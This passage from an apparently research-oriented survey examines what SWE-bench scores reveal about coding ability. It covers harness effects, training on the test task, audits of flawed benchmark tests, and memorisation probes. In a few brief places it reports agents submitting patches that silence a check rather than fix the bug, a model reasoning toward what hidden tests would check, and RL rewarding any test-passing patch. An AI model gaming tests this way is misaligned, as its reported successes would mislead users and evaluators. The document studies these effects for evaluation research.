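In *LIVE-SWE-AGENT*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) let the model build its own tools while it works. Their program extends mini-SWE-agent with instructions for writing tools and a prompt after every step asking whether a new tool would help. One model wrote an editing tool that warns when it can't find the text to replace. The standard command `sed` reports success then, so an agent may continue as if it had fixed a line that it never changed.

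| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Live-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 | 65.0% | 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.6% | 75.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2% | 77.4% |

Each gain on Verified is small enough that chance might explain it, but all four models improved. On a random 50 of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 62% without tool-making, 64% when only the initial instructions told it that it could make tools, and 76% when the program also reminded it after every step. The reminders seem to have helped more than the initial instructions, although 50 tasks are too few to measure the difference well.

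This is good evidence of elicitation because the model wrote the tools itself. But with the same prompts, GPT-5-Nano fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 tasks. It misunderstood what the tools were for and often got stuck in a loop. A harness that elicits more from a strong model can therefore understate what a weak one can do, and may exaggerate the benefit of the difference in their training.

### Supplying the missing information

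In *ORACLE-SWE*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) tried to identify the step that limits agents' success. They extracted five kinds of correct information from the gold patches and tests and added them to the agent's prompt, separately and together. The table shows success on bug-fixing tasks when the agent received one kind at a time.

| Information supplied | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 23.2% |
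| Existing tests that must keep passing | 29.2% |
| Where to edit | 37.1% |
| Which functions the fix should call | 37.7% |
| The chain of calls that leads to the fault | 39.8% |
| The fail-to-pass tests | 67.3% |

With all five hints, every combination of model and benchmark tested reached at least 97%. One of these was GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on 459 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The hints give away much of the solution, since they include the tests and the function calls in the gold patch. Still, the result shows that GPT-4o could write nearly all of these repairs once it was told what to change, where and with which functions.

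The prompt contained information the model hadn't found for itself, so this isn't elicitation in the usual sense. Li and colleagues therefore also had agents gather the information without seeing the answers. On a sample of 100 tasks, GPT-4o's success rate at repairing bugs rose by 26 points when GPT-5 wrote the tests to reproduce them. When GPT-4o gathered its own information in a separate first stage, the gain was at most 4 points. Since splitting up the work brought out little extra ability, GPT-4o probably did lack skill at investigating problems.

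Some of the difficulty comes from the tasks themselves. Li and colleagues replaced the fail-to-pass test code with a plain-language list of required features, and the benefit shrank by only 4%. Much of the benefit came from a clearer account of what the issue's author wanted. More training can make a model better at guessing unstated requirements, but a low score on a vague issue is weak evidence that the model can't repair code.

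### What a gain with fixed weights shows

When the same model scores higher in a new harness, the gain can't come from acquisition, because the weights haven't changed. The gain usually comes from elicitation, but if the harness adds a search program or a second model that picks the best patch, some of it comes from that addition.

A gain with fixed weights also doesn't show which training stage supplied the ability. GLM 5.1 had finished all its training before Zheng and colleagues changed how it submitted patches, so the ability could have come from pretraining, mid-training or post-training. To investigate a particular stage, an experimenter would have to run the checkpoints from before and after it in several harnesses. The stage more likely taught a new skill if the later checkpoint does better in all of them, but it probably elicited an existing one if the gain disappears in a better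 harness. NVIDIA's test of Lightning in six harnesses comes closest to this experiment, and it found that the size of the benefit from mid-training depended heavily on the harness.

Familiarity with a harness can also come from post-training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* found that GLM-5 scored 66.9% on SWE-bench Multilingual in Cursor's harness, 6.4 points below its developer's figure. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 75.8%, 2 points below Anthropic's figure. GLM-5 may have learned habits that suit its developer's tools. But Cursor's prompt also gave no instructions about writing or running tests, which may have lowered some models' scores more than others'.

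### Training on the test task

Models also differ in how much they have been trained on the kind of task a benchmark tests. In *Training on the Test Task*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) argue that this training distorts comparisons even when no model has seen the actual questions. They regard such training as legitimate and distinguish it from contamination. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining data, or choose the data that gives the best benchmark scores.

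They tested 56 base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GSM8K, the set of school maths problems. To compare older and newer models that had used the same amount of computing, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $c_e$ is the point where scores begin to rise above chance, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead, which was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

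They then fine-tuned every model on the same task-specific data, about 30 million tokens for MMLU and 200 million for maths, with three passes over each set. The older models improved much more, and the newer models' remaining lead was small and not statistically significant. As a check, they compared fine-tuned and untouched versions of the older models alone. The fine-tuned versions had a similar lead, which disappeared after further fine-tuning of both groups.

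Another experiment makes it unlikely that memorised questions are the explanation. Newer models had no clear advantage on two other tests, ARC and HellaSwag, until the team rewrote them in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The newer models seem to have been better at answering questions in that format.

It is less clear that the older models already had the ability, because 200 million tokens of worked maths can teach some maths as well as the answer format. The result shows that a modest amount of training can remove the newer models' lead, but not whether it elicited a skill or taught one.

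*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) recommends making this preparation a standard part of benchmarking. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) develops a version that needs almost no data. This version uses RL to train the model first on a single example with a known answer, then on the benchmark's questions without their answers. In the second step, it rewards each reply that agrees with the majority of the model's replies.

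Before this preparation, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points on maths problems. Afterwards the gap nearly disappeared, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill kept its lead. That fits Yue and colleagues' view that RL mostly amplifies existing abilities while distillation can add new ones. But Alibaba had already trained this base model specifically for maths, so the result suggests only that the model had the ability before the later fine-tuning.

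### What the remedy would require for SWE-bench

To apply this remedy to SWE-bench, an evaluator would fine-tune every model on the same agent trajectories and then test them in the same harness. The evaluator would need access to the weights or a developer willing to run the training, so most outside comparisons of the leading commercial models can't use this method.

For open models, good data are harder to get than the compute for fine-tuning. OpenSWE cost $1.47 million, while five passes over the strong fine-tuning set from *daVinci-Dev* total about 3.5 billion tokens, less than 0.03% of the tokens used in pretraining and mid-training Meta's CWM.

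The choice of data could also determine the result. In Wang and Heckel's experiments, one base model's score on a maths benchmark varied by more than 16 points depending on which 1,000 examples they used for fine-tuning. With software trajectories, the teacher's habits might suit some models better than others. Strong students might also all end up near the teacher's level, which would hide differences between them.

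Their RL version needs no teacher but doesn't transfer easily to patches. A majority vote works when correct answers are identical, as in maths, but two correct patches can look quite different. An evaluator could instead group patches by how they behave on tests the model writes, but those tests are unreliable. When Li and colleagues checked signals that agents had extracted, the reproduction tests fully captured the issue only 20.5% of the time.

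The mid-training ablations apply this remedy on a small scale, because they give models with and without mid-training the same fine-tuning. In *daVinci-Dev*, stronger fine-tuning removed most of the 72B model's gain from pull-request mid-training. By Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' reasoning, much of that gain was preparation for the task. By contrast, the mid-training gain of NVIDIA's models on SWE-bench Verified grew with longer fine-tuning.

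### What developers disclose

Developers of open-weight models publish more about training than most of their competitors, but rarely enough to show what each stage contributes. The table lists the main disclosures about agent training in four reports from 2025 and the developers' self-reported scores on SWE-bench Verified.

| Model | Parameters (active) | Disclosed training | Score and harness |
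|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion (32 billion) | Synthetic tool-use trajectories in fine-tuning, then RL | 65.8%, own agent |
| GLM-4.5 | 355 billion (32 billion) | Mid-training on repositories, issues, pull requests and synthetic agent trajectories, then fine-tuning and RL | 64.2%, OpenHands |
| Qwen3-Coder | 480 billion (35 billion) | Pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens, 70% of them code, then RL on long software tasks | 67.0%, OpenHands |
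| MiniMax-M1 | 456 billion (46 billion) | Continued pretraining on 7.5 trillion tokens, then fine-tuning and RL that included software issues | 56.0%, modified Agentless |

GLM-4.5 was trained on agent trajectories in mid-training, while Moonshot described Kimi K2's as part of post-training. Their scores differ by less than two points, but the choice of stage could still have a large effect, because the models also differ in size, pretraining data, RL and harness, and any of these differences could have masked it.

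Comparing more models of this kind wouldn't necessarily show which changes caused the differences in score. Four models give three independent differences, while at least five things changed: size, pretraining data, mid-training data, post-training and harness. Even if each change added or subtracted a fixed number of points, many combinations of effects would fit the scores equally well. In practice the effects also depend on one another, as the ablations with weak and strong fine-tuning show.

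A regression over many models, like the one Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues ran, might show more about where the ability comes from. It would need the number of agent trajectories each model saw at each stage, which developers seldom publish. Companies also label training stages differently, and even "post-training" covers very different processes. For example, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, for which the company reported a score of 73.4%, went through RL on coding tasks and then distillation from several specialised teachers.

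Later comparisons have the same problem. Song and colleagues list MiniMax-M2.1 at 74.0%, GLM-4.7 at 73.8% and DeepSeek-V3.2 at 73.1%, each measured in its developer's internal harness. The gap between the highest and lowest scores is about five tasks. When Song and colleagues ran GLM-4.7 in their own harness, its score changed by more than seven points.

Cursor's disclosures about Composer 2 are more useful because Cursor names the starting model, so outsiders can measure the total gain from Cursor's training. They would need the intermediate checkpoints to divide that gain between training stages.

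### Equal scores and different abilities

Two models can also score about the same on SWE-bench without having the same abilities. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, scored 73.3% on Verified, close to GPT-5's 74.9%. It argues that this similarity doesn't match the models' accuracy on broader tests such as Terminal-Bench, but it doesn't give their scores there.

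The near-tie between GPT-5 and Haiku 4.5 is hard to interpret even on SWE-bench Verified, because GPT-5 scored only 65.0% in mini-SWE-agent. Its score therefore varies by about 10 points with the set-up, which is six times its lead over Haiku 4.5.

GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 make a better comparison because Cursor ran both in its own harness. On SWE-bench Multilingual, GPT-5.2 scored 68.3% and GLM-5 scored 66.9%. On CursorBench, whose tasks come from the work of Cursor's engineers, they scored 56.5% and 42.7%. The median CursorBench task involves changing 181 lines, compared with 7 to 10 on the public benchmarks, and its description is much shorter. GPT-5.2 may therefore be better than GLM-5 at large or vaguely described tasks.

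However, two models with similar scores on one benchmark can also have similar scores on another. GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were again nearly level on Terminal-Bench, at 60.5% and 59.6%. A company built CursorBench around its own product and keeps it private, so outsiders can't check whether its tasks favour some models.

The hardest tasks can also show a difference between models that the other tasks don't. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash tied on 591 of the 642 tasks in Dan and colleagues' repaired benchmark. On the other 51, which the team had chosen because several models failed them, GPT-6 Astra solved 46 and Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 30.

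If one developer relies on mid-training and another on RL, their models can get the same score on SWE-bench Verified without having learned the same skills. One model may have practised short bug fixes intensively, while the other learned broader skills that the benchmark hardly tests.

### Under-elicitation in evaluations

Safety evaluators need to know what a model could do with better preparation, so they treat a low score as a possible failure of the test. In its 2024 guidelines on capability elicitation, METR advises evaluators to read failed runs and separate real failures from spurious ones, which modest further work could probably fix. Spurious failures include refusing, misusing a tool and giving up early. GLM 5.1's unusable patches would be a clear example. METR also recommends a safety margin for abilities that later post-training might bring out.

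Evaluators should improve a harness on separate tasks from those used to test it, or they may fit it to the test. Zheng and colleagues tried a method that automatically rewrites a harness in response to its results, and Qwen 3.6-flash's score rose from 38.5% to 45.1%. They warn against treating this as a fair win over the other harnesses because the method improved the harness on the same tasks used for the final test.

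Safety evaluators want the highest score that a realistic user could reach, but researchers studying what a training stage adds need to put equal effort into eliciting ability from the checkpoints from before and after that stage. Developers usually tune prompts and tools for the finished model, so running the earlier checkpoint in the same harness can make the stage seem to add more ability than it did.

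## Audits of the benchmarks' tests

A resolve rate also depends on the hidden tests, which can fail a correct patch or pass a wrong one. Both errors matter to the question of when coding ability is acquired, because a stage of training can change how often each one affects a model's score.

### Correct patches that fail

In February 2026, OpenAI published the audit behind its decision to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. At least six software engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that o3, one of OpenAI's 2025 models, did not solve consistently in 64 runs. Another team checked every problem the engineers reported. OpenAI found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 82 of the tasks (59.4%).

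In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they required details of the code that a correct fix didn't need. In another 18.8%, they were too wide, meaning they checked for behaviour the issue never mentioned. A further 5.1% had other faults.

The task pylint-4551 has an overly narrow test. Pylint includes a tool that draws diagrams of Python classes, and the issue asks it to show the types that programmers write in their code. The human developer's fix added a function called `get_annotation`, which the test file imports by name. A patch that produces the right diagrams but lacks a function of that name fails with an import error before any test runs.

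The tests for sympy-18199 are too wide because they cover problems that the issue doesn't describe. SymPy is a mathematics library, and its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose $n$th power leaves a given remainder when divided by $p$. According to the issue, the function misses the answer 0 when the remainder is zero. The original pull request fixed this and two other issues, and the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the described problem but failed the tests for the other two.

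OpenAI audited only tasks that o3 often failed, so the 82 flawed tasks it found, 16% of the benchmark, are a minimum. This selection also made the audit unlikely to find tests that are too easy to pass. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that only 5–10% of tasks were flawed, partly because every task comes from a fix that maintainers had accepted. But the tests that come with an accepted fix can still reject other good fixes.

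In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) checked all 500 tasks for over-strict tests. They gave two language models each issue and its tests, and asked whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 tasks, or 23%. On a separate set of tasks that people had already assessed, the two models together caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones.

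One flagged task is to stop a date-picking form in Django from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly the text `0-0-0`, which isn't in the issue. A fix that returns what the user typed, as the form already does for other invalid dates, stops the crash but fails the test.

Aggarwal and Hu then had a model loosen the tests' over-strict requirements and regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests on flagged tasks. With the looser tests, 61% passed. Weakening any test lets some failed patches pass, so for comparison they also made the model loosen tests on tasks that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches there passed. The 61% is an upper limit on the share of these patches that are correct, because a patch may be wrong in a part that the loosened tests no longer check.

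METR found far fewer wrongly rejected patches. It asked maintainers of three benchmark projects to review 31 patches for 27 issues, all of which had failed the tests. The maintainers would have accepted a patch for only one issue, though with so few issues the true rate could still be as high as 19%. They also applied a stricter standard than whether a patch solved the reported problem, since they turned down about a third of the human-written fixes as well.

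### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI dropped Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew that recommendation after an audit of the 731 public tasks. An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. In one review, AI agents inspected each project and ran its tests, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the 731). In the other, five engineers examined each task and found 249 broken (34.1%).

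The auditors sorted the flaws into four kinds: over-strict tests, prompts that leave out something the tests require, tests that check too little of the requested feature, and prompts that suggest the wrong behaviour. The earlier audit called the first two narrow and wide tests. The engineers and the agent review disagreed most about tests that check too little. The engineers chose this label most often for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents did so for 4.1%.

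Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-bench Pro, although in 223 cases they changed only the files that run and read the tests. When a requirement was missing from the instructions, they usually added it and left the tests alone. A second engineer then had to solve the task from the new text without seeing the original fix.

One repaired task is to scan the applications installed on a Mac. The hidden test requires the name "Sample" for an application stored as `Sample.app`, but the original instructions didn't mention removing the extension. None of the systems in the earlier runs solved the task. After the engineers added the missing instruction, all five systems they tested solved it. The earlier failures therefore had little to do with programming skill, and a model that had learned to drop the extension would have seemed better at programming than it was.

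### Wrong patches that pass

Weak tests have the opposite effect, because they pass incorrect patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench tasks. The researchers ran these on the gold patch and on agents' patches that had passed the original tests, and two of them reviewed any disagreement. They found weak tests in 26 of the SWE-bench Verified tasks. Of the 584 agent patches that had passed the original tests for those tasks, 92 were wrong.

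For example, one SWE-bench Lite task was to make Seaborn, a charting library, fit a curve to data with missing values. The original test had values missing from both the x and y data. One agent's patch removed the missing values from x and y separately and raised an error if their lengths then differed. It passed the test but failed when only the x data had a gap.

Yu and colleagues also repaired the program that reads the test results, because it sometimes misread a test's name when the log entry ran over two lines. With both changes, they found 169 wrong passes among 45 agents on Verified, which is fewer than four tasks per agent, or about 0.8 points on the average score. Correcting these passes changed 11 of the 45 rankings and produced a tie for first place between agents that had been 0.8 points apart.

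*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) studied three agents in more depth and found a larger correction. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. When Wang, Pradel and Liu ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the previously passing patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by an average of 4.5 points.

They then had a language model write tests that would pass with the gold patch and fail with the agent's patch, or the reverse. It succeeded for 29.6% of the passing patches. A patch that behaves differently from the gold patch isn't always wrong, so the researchers read 77 of these patches closely. They judged 22 to be wrong and four to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51 because the issue descriptions didn't specify the correct behavior. From this they estimate that at least 11% of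 passing patches are wrong, which inflates the three agents' scores by about 6 points.

Some of the wrong patches hid a fault instead of repairing it. For example, SymPy wrongly reported imaginary coordinates when a user created a point with automatic simplification turned off. One agent switched off the check in that situation, which removed the false error but also let SymPy accept points that really did have imaginary coordinates.

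*SWE-ABS* (2026) describes an adversarial method that first adds tests for code the original tests never reach. It then creates wrong patches that pass and writes further tests to reject them. Aggarwal and Hu report that these tests rejected about 20% of the passing patches from the top 30 entries on the Verified leaderboard.

However, adding tests can make a benchmark too strict if the new tests check something the issue left open. *TestJack* (2026) found unstated requirements in 29 of the DeepSWE benchmark's 113 tasks. In those tasks, the reference solution included a behaviour that the prompt didn't mention. Most of the models that passed had skipped that behaviour, so a test for it would fail them for not guessing it.

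False passes have little effect on a comparison between two versions of a model if they make up the same share of each version's passes. Suppose a training stage raises the score from 50% to 54%, and 11% of the passes are wrong both before and after. The true rates are then 44.5% and 48.1%, so the gain shrinks from 4 points to 3.6. But if training also raises the share of wrong passes to 15%, the true rate after training is 45.9% and the gain is 1.4 points. RL could have this effect, because it rewards any patch that passes the tests. The ablations of mid-training and RL rarely report how many passing patches were wrong, so we can't tell how much this affects their results.

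### Patches that maintainers wouldn't merge

METR applied a stricter standard than passing more tests, which was whether a project's maintainers would merge the patch. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the projects in Verified, reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues. The patches came from five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, and they didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have merged 68% of the human fixes, even though all 47 had been merged years earlier.

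METR divided each model's acceptance rate by that 68% to allow for reviewers' changing standards, so a 34% acceptance rate would become an adjusted score of 50%. On average, the adjusted scores were still 24 percentage points below the automatic test scores. By this measure, maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass the tests.

The reasons for rejection ranged from poor style to failing to fix the reported problem or breaking other code. Style matters less to the question of ability, because a model may be able to follow a project's conventions if asked. METR similarly doesn't claim that the models lack the ability to satisfy maintainers. The models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and revises the patch.

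Test scores can also rise without much increase in mergeable work. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the share of patches that passed both the tests and the review hardly changed, but more of the unsuccessful patches passed the tests and had poor code quality instead of failing the tests. That is progress, but a resolve rate counts those patches as complete successes. METR also found that adjusted merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but it considers this weak evidence because the result depends on which models it includes.

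The models in METR's study are now old. Claude Opus 5.5 has the top score, 45.5%, on Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which grades larger tasks by criteria that open-source maintainers wrote. The score suggests that the best models still have difficulty meeting maintainers' standards. But the tasks are much harder than those in Verified, so the score doesn't show how many of today's passing Verified patches a maintainer would merge. Cognition also sells a coding agent, so it has a commercial interest in what the benchmark measures.

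### Passing at least 67 of 82 flawed tasks

A model with the top score of 97% that *SLR-Eval* reports for Verified fails only 15 of the 500 tasks. Even if all 15 are among the 82 that OpenAI found to be flawed, the model passes the other 67:

$$82 - (500 - 485) = 67$$

That is at least 82% of a group of tasks that OpenAI described as "extremely difficult or impossible" because of their flaws. OpenAI had already noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company considered almost impossible. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that nobody outside OpenAI can check which flawed tasks a newer model passes, because the company published its findings without the labels for each task.

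A model may pass a flawed test because it remembers the fix. OpenAI got models from three companies to reproduce parts of gold patches or issue texts, and a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` can use it when a test requires it. Memory would explain success on any kind of flawed test, however arbitrary the requirement.

OpenAI's auditors may also have overestimated how much the flaws matter. A test that rejects some correct patches still accepts others, so a flawed task isn't necessarily impossible. The auditors may also have flagged some tasks wrongly. When Dan and colleagues had engineers check the 200 Pro tasks that their AI-assisted audits had flagged, the engineers rejected 45 of the flags. If OpenAI's auditors were wrong equally often, about 64 of the 82 Verified tasks would be flawed, and a model that scored 97% would still pass at least 49 of them.

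Guessing could explain some of the passes. The module that needs `get_annotation` also has a `get_visibility` function, so a programmer who follows the existing names might well guess the right name. But guesses would have to succeed about four times in five to produce 67 passes. That rate is plausible for a predictable name, but much less so for the text `0-0-0` or for two extra bugs that the issue doesn't mention.

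An evaluator may have repaired the flawed tasks or left them out. Vals AI's 97% score covers all 500 tasks, so omission can't explain it, but repairs to the tests or the software around them could have made some tasks easier. Omission matters a great deal for scores on a smaller set. If an evaluator dropped 16 tasks, all of them flawed, a model that failed 15 of the remaining 484 would have to pass only 51 flawed tasks.

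Finally, the model may have learned what tests of this kind usually expect. These explanations can all be true at once, and the total doesn't show how much each contributes.

Aggarwal and Hu's results show how much of the recent progress could involve such tests. On average, the top 30 public entries resolved 31% of the 117 flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The table converts those rates into task counts and compares them with the counts implied by a score of 97%.

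| Tasks in Verified | Total | Resolved by the top 30 entries, on average | Resolved at a score of 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as over-strict | 117 | 36 | 102 to 117 |
| Not flagged | 383 | 337 | 368 to 383 |
| All | 500 | 373 | 485 |

Going from an average of 373 tasks to 485 is a gain of 112 tasks, of which at least 66 must be flagged. So most of the improvement came on tasks whose tests seem to require something the issue doesn't state. The flagged tasks may also be harder in other ways, and better engineering probably explains part of the gain on them. But a difference of a few points between two strong models is very weak evidence that one repairs software better.

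### Learning what the tests expect

Training can teach a model to meet incidental requirements in tests, because developers build most training tasks the way SWE-bench was built, from a pull request and its tests. Suppose a model attempts one of these tasks ten times under RL and fixes the bug every time. Half of the patches raise an error with the wording the test requires, and the other half use different wording that is just as clear. The first five get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. With GRPO, their advantages are +1 and −1, so training makes the model more likely to use the required wording even though all ten repairs are equally good.

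Over thousands of tasks, the model could learn to copy the phrasing of existing error messages, name new functions in the style of nearby ones and fix related bugs in the same function. Some of this is good engineering, since maintainers like consistent names and careful developers look for related bugs. But a habit of returning whatever value an open-source project's maintainers would probably have chosen helps mainly with tests that pass only with that value.

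A model can learn these habits at every stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning usually keeps only trajectories that pass the tests, which excludes correct repairs that made a different choice. Mid-training on pull requests runs no tests, but it still exposes the model to the names and values maintainers chose. If both stages teach the same conventions, that could be one reason pull-request data added so little in *daVinci-Dev* once the fine-tuning was strong.

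The evidence that this happens is mostly indirect. In Aggarwal and Hu's validation set, the judges flagged four tasks that human reviewers had considered fine. The tests required details such as a particular list order or an exact error message, yet nearly all the top agents passed. The researchers conclude that agents tend to make the choices the tests expect, but can't tell whether the agents guessed those details, worked them out from the project or remembered them.

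The best evidence that practice with a type of test can raise scores comes from Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who studied multiple-choice and maths benchmarks rather than software repair. That practice may also have taught the models some of the subject.

Some results count against conventions as the main explanation. The tasks that Mehta and colleagues used to train Kimi K2.7 Code spelled out each requirement, so the model had less to gain from guessing what a hidden test would check. Its scores on outside benchmarks still rose. Dan and colleagues examined 27 Pro tasks whose instructions they had repaired. Every system in the earlier runs had failed 18 of them, and after the repairs all the frontier systems solved 15. Training hadn't taught those models enough about tests to fill in the details missing from the original instructions.

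Aggarwal and Hu's loosened tests could measure the effect more directly. A researcher could take a model's patches from before and after a stage of training and grade them with both the original and the loosened tests. If the score rose from 50% to 56% on the original tests but stayed at 60% on the loosened ones, the model was fixing just as many bugs before the stage and had only learned which fixes pass the original tests. If the score also rose by 6 points on the loosened tests, learned conventions would be a poor explanation. Nobody seems to have made this comparison for mid-training or for RL. It would need only the saved patches and a new round of grading, which takes far less compute than training another model.

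## Audits for memorised and leaked solutions

A model can memorise a fix during training, and a good prompt or some RL can bring it out later. From the scores alone, this looks like eliciting a coding skill, but SWE-bench wasn't designed to measure recall of patches. Memorisation can also distort the results of repeated sampling. Suppose a model reproduces a memorised patch once in 100 attempts, and RL makes it do so every time. The pass@k curves from before and after RL will meet at large k, and a researcher may conclude that the model could already repair the bug.

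Training can give a model several kinds of useful knowledge about a benchmark task. One is familiarity with the project, such as knowing that Django keeps its login code in `django/contrib/auth/backends.py`. An engineer who had worked on Django would know this too, so it is a fair part of the skill, though it won't help with a company's private code. Knowledge of later versions is more of a problem, because knowing what the next release added is a hint that nobody had when the issue was open. Recalling the gold patch gives the model the answer. Auditors often present evidence of one kind of knowledge as evidence of another.

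### OpenAI's memory probe

As part of its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's ID, the issue, the gold patch and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to get the other model to reveal details of the task, and it could change the prompts or write the first words of the reply. A judge model rated how much new information the other model revealed. In the strongest cases, another judge checked that GPT-5's prompts hadn't revealed too much.

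All three models recalled details of some tasks. In the clearest example, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the ID `django__django-11099`. It described the issue, which was that a username could end with a line break, and wrote out the corrected regular expressions for Django's username checks.

The Claude example is weak evidence that the model had memorised the fix. Claude Opus 4.5 named the right file and method for an Astropy task and quoted a comment in the code word for word. But the human fix deleted that comment and the code below it, so both are in the unfixed repository that every agent receives. GPT-5's question to Claude had also described the change. Claude clearly remembered Astropy's old code, which shows familiarity with the project, but it revealed little about the fix beyond what the question had told it.

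The example for GPT-5.2 is the Django login task, `django__django-11451`. Given part of the issue's title, the model recalled the file, the function and the two-line early exit. OpenAI calls this the exact gold patch, but GPT-5.2 put the two lines at the top of the function, where they would break logins by email address. The lines also appear in Augustin's ticket, so GPT-5.2 may have remembered the ticket instead of the patch.

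Another Django task, `django__django-14725`, shows how knowledge of later versions can help even if a model remembers only the release notes. The tests require a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added such a parameter in about version 4.1 and decided to implement it because hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

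This was one of the 31 nearly impossible tasks that GPT-5.2 solved. Together they make up 6.2 points of a score on Verified, but memory may add less than that if GPT-5.2 guessed some of the missing details, or more if memory also helped it on tasks with sound tests.

The probe doesn't answer the question either. OpenAI published examples but not the share of tasks each model could recall, and it didn't compare scores with and without recall. A model may recall something under 15 rounds of questioning that it would never use in a normal run. It may also benefit from having seen a fix it can't recite.

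In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model a little at a time, and people checked the replies for details that weren't yet in the prompt. Every model showed some sign of memory on more than 65% of the tasks, and recalled part of the patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes naming the right file or function, which a model could do from familiarity with the project.

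### Naming the file without seeing the code

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) asked ten OpenAI and Anthropic models to name a file that needed fixing. The models received the issue text and the project's name, but no code or list of files. The table averages the published results.

| Source of the tasks | Average accuracy | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
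| SWE-bench Verified | 67% | 60–76% |
| Rest of SWE-bench | 64% | 57–71% |
| Newer issues in the same projects | 50% | 43–59% |
| Other popular Python projects | 50% | 46–56% |

About a quarter of the issues mention a file path or an import, which can reveal the answer. The pattern was much the same without those issues. OpenAI's o3, the most accurate model, scored 70% on Verified and 47% on the other projects.

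Liang and colleagues conclude that models have memorised particular tasks and are also biased towards the benchmark's projects. Their averages support the first conclusion better than the second. If familiarity with Django and the other projects explained the high scores, it should also have helped with newer issues in those projects. The models did no better on these than on issues from outside projects. But the right file may be harder to identify for newer issues, for example if developers have moved files since the model's training, and this could hide a benefit from familiarity.

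A model can know which file to edit without knowing the patch. In another test, Liang and colleagues removed the functions that the gold patch changes and had models write them again. On Verified tasks, 35% of the five-token sequences Claude Opus 4 wrote matched the real code, compared with 18% on newer issues in the same projects. OpenAI's o3-mini matched only 4% on Verified, although it had named the right file 68% of the time. Its low match rate may reflect a different coding style, but it gives little evidence that o3-mini remembered the functions.

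In *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?*, Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan (2025) repeated the file test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They compared Verified with tasks from BeetleBox, another collection of bugs, and from the newer SWE-rebench. They emphasise how often a model named every file that needed changing, which happened several times more often on Verified. This measure favours Verified because its fixes are small and usually confined to one file.

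The share of tasks with at least one correct file is a fairer measure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a correct file for 71% of the Verified tasks and 39% of the SWE-rebench tasks from January 2025. When it also received a list of the project's files, it scored 82% on both. An agent can always list the files, so remembering their names may save it some searching without changing whether it finds the right one.

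### How many points memory adds

Wu, He and colleagues (2026), in *BenchChecker*, tried to measure how contamination affects the resolve rate. They assumed that developers train on recent copies of public projects, so they counted a task as contaminated if the human fix was still in the project at a model's training cutoff. By this rule, 174 of the 500 Verified tasks were clean for most of the leading systems.

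The top ten entries on the leaderboard in October 2025 all scored lower on the clean tasks, by 5% to 12% of their original scores. The TRAE agent fell from 78.8% to 74.7%, and OpenHands with Claude 4 Sonnet fell from 70.4% to 62.1%.

Some of that fall comes from difficulty. The clean set contains 25 of the 42 tasks that OpenAI's reviewers expected to take one to four hours, and only 57 of the 194 shortest ones. The published counts allow a correction. If $n_d$ is the number of clean tasks at difficulty $d$ and $s_d$ is the system's score on all the tasks at that difficulty, its expected score on the clean set is

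$$E = \sum_d \frac{n_d}{174}\, s_d$$

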